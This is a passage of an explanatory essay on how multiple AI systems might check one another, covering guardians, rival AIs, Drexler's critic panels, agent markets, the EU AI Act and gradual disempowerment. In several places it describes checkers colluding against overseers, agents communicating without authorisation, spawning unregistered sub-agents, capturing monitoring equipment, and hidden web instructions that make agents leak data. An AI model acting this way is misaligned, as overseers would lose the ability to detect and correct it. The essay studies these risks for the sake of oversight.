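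A regulator that cannot match the variety of the people it regulates can instead reduce that variety, by persuading them to want the same things or by removing the choices it predicts badly. Dubarle and Wiener both feared this. Reducing variety would improve the regulator's forecasts without any new understanding. If a machine's accuracy rose from 60% to 90%, its owners would need to check whether it had learned more about people or had reduced their choices.

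## Could AI systems keep one another in check across a society?

If one machine regulated a whole society, its owners might be the only people able to check it. Several researchers and writers propose having many AI systems check one another instead. They disagree about whether the checkers should be supervisors, rivals, specialists or traders in a market.

### Four ways to arrange the checking

In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren, a computer scientist, proposed supervisors that they called AI guardians. They argued that people cannot supervise AI systems unaided because these systems keep learning after launch, make many choices on their own and work in ways that even their programmers may not understand.

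A self-driving car that learns from traffic will find that many drivers break the speed limit, and it may start to do the same. An onboard guardian would compare the car's behaviour with the law and correct it. This is negative feedback from a stacked controller whose set point stays fixed while the car's habits change. Other guardians would audit a hospital's treatment software or warn a military contractor that hackers keep breaking in. If the contractor ignored the warnings, the guardian could alert the contractor's clients or suspend its security clearance.

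The Etzionis suggested an "ethics bot" for moral choices that the law leaves to individuals. The bot would infer a person's values from past behaviour, and might then set their financial software to buy only shares in green companies. If the bot also learned from those purchases, it could reinforce an early mistake.

David Brin, a science fiction writer who trained as a physicist, would have rival AI systems check one another. In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he proposes that every powerful AI system should have a registered identity, tied to a particular piece of hardware, so that others can hold it responsible. Systems would earn memory or processing power by exposing one another's misdeeds. Customers and other AI systems would refuse to deal with any system that failed an identity check. Misconduct would therefore lead to exposure and then to lost business, a feedback loop much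 like the one among the lawyers, businesses and scientists whom Brin offered as models in a piece for the Imagining the Digital Future Center. He expects it to keep working as AI improves, because the systems doing the watching would improve too. According to Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), he now wants a unique digital licence for every agent. He admits that he does not know whether the plan will work.

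The engineer Eric Drexler proposed dividing the work among specialised AI systems in his technical report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), and later in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, published by AI Prospects. Suppose a city needs a flood barrier. Several AI systems would compete to design it, and others would compete to find flaws in the designs. People would choose a design, and specialised agents would carry out each stage within a fixed budget. Other systems would monitor the work and report to the people in charge, who could change the plan. Feedback would pass through people, and no single system would handle the whole project.

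Researchers at Google DeepMind propose using markets to keep AI agents in check. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a "sandbox economy" in which AI agents trade with one another and have controlled connections to the human economy. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) adds a long list of controls. An agent registered as a data analyst could open only the databases that an analyst needs. It would build a reputation from its past work and pay a deposit before taking on a risky job. It would lose the deposit if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. If transactions suddenly surged, automatic controls would slow the agents responsible or, in a serious case, pause all non-essential activity.

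A deposit deters cheating only if someone is likely to detect it. Suppose an agent can gain £1,000 by cheating, and the overseer catches one cheat in ten and takes back the gain as well as the deposit. Cheating is then profitable on average unless the deposit is at least £9,000. If the overseer catches half of all cheats, a £1,000 deposit is enough. But large deposits would keep small, honest firms out of the market. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures still need development.

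### Would the checkers collude?

None of these arrangements works if the checkers side with the systems they check. Drexler argues that collusion depends on circumstances that designers can choose.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| Only a few systems need to take part | Many systems need to take part |
| It can survive some defectors | A single defector ruins it |
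| The systems have similar histories and aims | Their histories differ and their aims conflict |
| Any two systems can communicate | Information flows through a few limited channels |
| They meet repeatedly and can observe one another's actions | Each makes a single decision and observes little |
| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack shared knowledge of their situation |

Suppose a design for the flood barrier hides a danger, and each of ten AI critics has an independent one-in-five chance of exposing it. All ten would fail to expose it about 11% of the time, and thirty critics would all fail about 0.1% of the time. Real critics would do less well because AI models share many of their errors, so they could all miss the same danger even without colluding.

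The calculation also assumes that one objection is enough to stop a plan. If false alarms led the city to require objections from a majority of critics, collusion could succeed even if several critics defected.

Drexler's opponents think that sufficiently capable systems would find a way to cooperate against people however their designers arranged them. Systems that can predict one another's choices may not need to communicate to do this. Drexler replies that this argument assumes shared interests and mutual trust. In his design, each model stays fixed and treats each question as a separate decision, so it has no chance to build trust or punish another model for failing to cooperate. Neither side has proved its case, and much depends on whether designers can maintain Drexler's conditions. It is discouraging that OpenAI was slow to recognise unauthorised communication between its own agents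 in 2026.

Markets are more exposed to collusion than Drexler's panels of critics. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs could not send messages and had no instruction to collude, but two competing sellers still captured about 85% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. If one cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. With four sellers the figure fell to 56%. The drop supports Drexler's point about numbers, but 56% is still a great deal of collusion.

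The programs learned to do this because they met repeatedly and could observe one another's prices. A reputation system needs the same two conditions, since an agent earns a good name only through repeated, visible conduct. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore search transaction records for signs of collusion, such as goods sold in a circle or supposedly independent agents fixing prices together. They would also keep the monitoring details secret so that agents could not stay just below the threshold for a pause, but honest firms would then be unable to tell how close they were to triggering one.

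Some guardians can avoid sharing the faults of the systems they check by being simple. Etzioni and Etzioni point out that a household circuit breaker is far less sophisticated than the electrical system it protects, yet quite reliable. A guardian that judges whether a hospital treated its patients ethically would need a much more capable model, which could share the faults of the software it audits.

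Owners can reduce shared faults only if they know what each agent is built from. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assesses three sources of this information: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. If an identifier recorded an agent's underlying model, a company could avoid choosing a checker built on the same model as the agent it checks. Many agents could still go unregistered, because an agent can create others to do part of its work and, when Chan and colleagues wrote, nobody had a method for detecting this.

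### Would rivals expose one another or attack?

Brin's rewards could encourage false accusations as well as true ones. Suppose an AI system earns 10 units of memory whenever a court upholds its accusation, and the court upholds 30% of true accusations and 5% of false ones. Without a penalty for failed accusations, a false one gains the system 0.5 units on average. With a penalty of 1 unit for each failure, a false accusation would lose 0.45 units on average, while a true one would still gain 2.3.

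But a conviction may also bring the accuser its rival's customers. If they are worth another 30 units, the accuser gains about 1 unit on average from a false accusation despite the penalty, and the court would have to raise the penalty above 2.1 units to deter it. If the rivals learned to forge evidence so well that the court upheld false accusations as often as true ones, any penalty would discourage true accusations as much as false ones.

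An accuser could also create the misconduct it reports. *Distributional AGI Safety* describes traps in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or database, and an agent that reads them leaks private data or approves a fraudulent payment. A rival could set such a trap and then claim a reward for reporting the leak. If systems answered each accusation with more than one of their own, accusations would escalate like Richardson's unstable arms race.

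Brin (2023) agrees that competition needs rules and referees, and courts and sports show that rules can limit rivalry. But he declines to say what procedure would govern disputes between AI systems, and he expects human institutions to be too slow to keep up with these systems. The referee would then have to be another AI system, which would itself need to be checked.

Rivalry is safer in Drexler's design because the critics can only argue. They might exaggerate a flaw to discredit a competitor, but they cannot seize its memory. The Etzionis' guardians do not compete, but people could still use them to harm rivals. If a guardian suspends the clearance of any contractor that is hacked repeatedly, a competitor has a reason to hire hackers.

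In a market, an attacker might use thousands of fake accounts to ruin a competitor's reputation with fake reviews. Tomašev and colleagues discuss how people could use fake accounts to claim an unfair share of resources, and suggest requiring each account holder to prove that they are a unique person, for example with an iris scan. The same check would make fake reviews harder to post, but would reduce privacy somewhat.

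Competition can also drive out careful agents. If safety checks raise an agent's price from £10 to £11 and customers cannot tell that it is safer, they will choose the cheaper agent. Tomašev and colleagues hope customers would pay more for agents with safety certificates, but they acknowledge that the risks of a complex task are hard to estimate in advance.

Brin wants rivals of roughly equal strength, which markets do not naturally produce. *Virtual Agent Economies* cites early evidence that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users. As a remedy, the paper proposes giving every user the same budget of a special currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing time. A more capable agent might still bid more cleverly, and the scheme would not help people who have no agent.

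### Who would direct the guardians?

Etzioni and Etzioni want people to have the final say, with an off switch for every guardian and every system it oversees. They give this authority to the people who build and use the technology, because those people are responsible for it. But a car maker might prefer a lenient guardian if a strict one made its cars slower than a competitor's. The Etzionis also expect courts and police to have their own guardians, which would check the manufacturer but give the state another way to surveil people.

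Brin rejects rule by a central agency and thinks rivalry is impossible if one corporation or government controls all the AI systems. Someone would still have to keep the register of identities, judge accusations and hand out memory, and could use any of those powers to favour friends. Brin hopes that much of the enforcement would come from refusals to do business. That spreads power widely only if there are many places to do business. If three companies ran nearly all the world's data centres, their refusal could shut a system out entirely.

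Drexler leaves the choice of plans to people but acknowledges that those who deploy AI may be incompetent, irresponsible or malicious. He proposes using advanced AI to build strong defences, so that one group's bad choice does less harm to everyone else, though someone would have to own those defences too.

Tomašev and colleagues describe the danger most directly. Their market needs some central equipment to register agents, monitor them and order pauses. Powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture that equipment and disable it or use it as a weapon. The paper calls for governors who remain "accountable and incorruptible" but does not explain how to find them. It does recommend limits on how much power and computing capacity any owner or group of agents can accumulate.

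Dividing the powers is a partial remedy. One body could keep the records, a second judge accusations and a third order pauses, so that nobody could both accuse a rival and shut it down. Each transfer would add delay, which matters when agents act within seconds, so an emergency pause could take effect immediately but expire after a day unless a separate body renewed it. The bodies would also need different owners and sources of information, or someone who gained control of one might be able to mislead the others.

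### Losing control while every machine works

Dividing power among AI systems leaves open what they should aim for. An essay from the Internet Governance Project argues that people still decide this, because machines have no values and pursue only the objectives people give them. It describes public policy as a high-level form of feedback, through which people can change markets, laws and institutions whose results they dislike. On this view, talk of AI escaping control distracts from the people who deploy it.

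Even if machines did only what people told them, people could still lose control. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, whose outcome is not a foregone conclusion, and reliably achieve them. They name four requirements:

- People must be able to set goals and change them later.
- They need a working control loop that senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes.
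- The loop needs enough variety to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The goals of its parts must be sufficiently aligned with the overall goal and with one another.

A village might depend on one shop that belongs to a chain. The chain uses one AI system to minimise waste at the warehouse, another to plan the cheapest delivery routes and a third to maximise profit. All three meet their targets, and together their decisions close the shop. The villagers can no longer reliably buy food, although no machine has malfunctioned or seized power. If the chain's managers can reopen the shop, they still have control at the company level. If they have forgotten how to run the business without the software, and the software cannot be given a goal such as "serve every village", they have lost some control too.

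Control in this sense depends on whose goals are at stake and at what level. Chin and colleagues also argue that people can lose control without AI gaining it, since disruption alone may be enough. Conversely, people might reliably get what they care about without directly controlling the AI systems involved.

Under this definition, people who have lost influence could still count as being in control if they adopt smaller goals and achieve them all. Chin and colleagues partly allow for this by counting the inability to set goals in some area of life as a loss of control. But an observer would still have to distinguish villagers who cannot demand a shop from those who no longer want one.

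Guardians, rivals and markets mainly meet the second and third requirements, because they add sensors, decisions and possible responses. They can also help with the fourth by catching agents that work against one another, but none of them gives the villagers a way to change the goal.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, applies a similar argument to whole societies. As Chin and colleagues summarise it, economies, cultures and states could each drift away from human preferences because of the incentives within them, until people cannot "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". This would not require any AI system to plan a takeover. Governments and companies have had a reason to keep people reasonably satisfied because they have needed them to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things, but AI could weaken that reason.

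Suppose taxes on wages provide 70% of a government's revenue, so a general strike is a powerful corrective signal. If taxes on automated companies later provide 90% of revenue, the government can ignore the same strike. In control terms, the people's feedback still reaches the government, but with a much lower gain. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring people's influence, strengthening it, and preventing AI from having too much influence.

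Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded that such an outcome is implausible if developers can easily make each AI system do what its user intends. People could then ask their own AI systems to warn them, negotiate for them and organise opposition while they still had the votes and property to make that opposition effective. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that obedient systems are enough, because a government's AI would obey the government just as well. A villager's assistant might explain why the shop closed without giving the villager a way to reopen it.

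The disagreement is partly about whether votes and property would still give people power once governments no longer needed their work. Nobody has observed a society in that position, so the argument relies on reasoning about incentives and on historical comparisons. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), on Drexler's report, describes a part of the argument that is easier to test, the worry that AI will be better at measurable goals, such as getting more clicks, than at vague ones, such as giving readers something of real value. Researchers could compare how quickly AI improves at each.

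### What companies and the law ask of human overseers

Companies already have to decide which parts of oversight to leave to machines. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) assign a different discipline to each scale of the problem: control theory to a single agent, the study of complex adaptive systems to groups of agents, cybernetics to teams of people and agents, and operations engineering to large automated fleets. They endorse having machines handle the variety of everyday cases while people set the boundaries and answer for the consequences.

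They turn Ashby's law into a test that a company could fail:

human variety × amplification by machines ≥ variety of the agents' behaviour at its peak

In the earlier example, the company's reviewers could make 8,000 decisions a day, while its agents took a million actions. If the number of actions is a proxy for variety, the company's machines would have to amplify the reviewers' capacity 125 times, or 1,250 times if the agents were ten times as active on their busiest day. Both figures would be lower if many of the actions needed the same response.

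An agent's freedom would depend on its record. For instance, a company might allow an agent 20 poor decisions in every 1,000. An agent well below that limit could act alone, while one approaching it would need approval more often. This feedback loop adjusts the agent's autonomy, but it works only if someone can recognise a poor decision.

Better automation can make the test harder to pass. A company that can launch agents without human help will soon have more of them, and the number of interactions among them will grow even faster. Telukunta and colleagues found that 82% of documented agent failures involved more than one of their four layers, and that none of 22 software tools fully covered the behaviour of groups. All 35 deployments they scored fell in the lowest band of their maturity scale, so the scale cannot be used to tell which companies are doing better. They also designed the categories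 and the scale themselves and worked from public sources, which may leave out a company's internal controls.

European law sets requirements for the human part of this work. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

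- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of the temptation to trust it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop it safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

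Article 14 does not require a person to review every decision, so a company could use machine overseers to sort cases. The company would still have to show that its staff can understand and overrule the result. An off switch would not be enough if the staff did not know when to use it. However, the article is mostly about keeping the control loop working. It lets an overseer reject a hiring system's choice of candidate, but it does not let applicants influence the criteria the system should use.

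The requirement, in Article 14, is not yet in force. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Telukunta and colleagues, in a paper dated 12 August 2026, still describe Article 14 as enforceable from that month.
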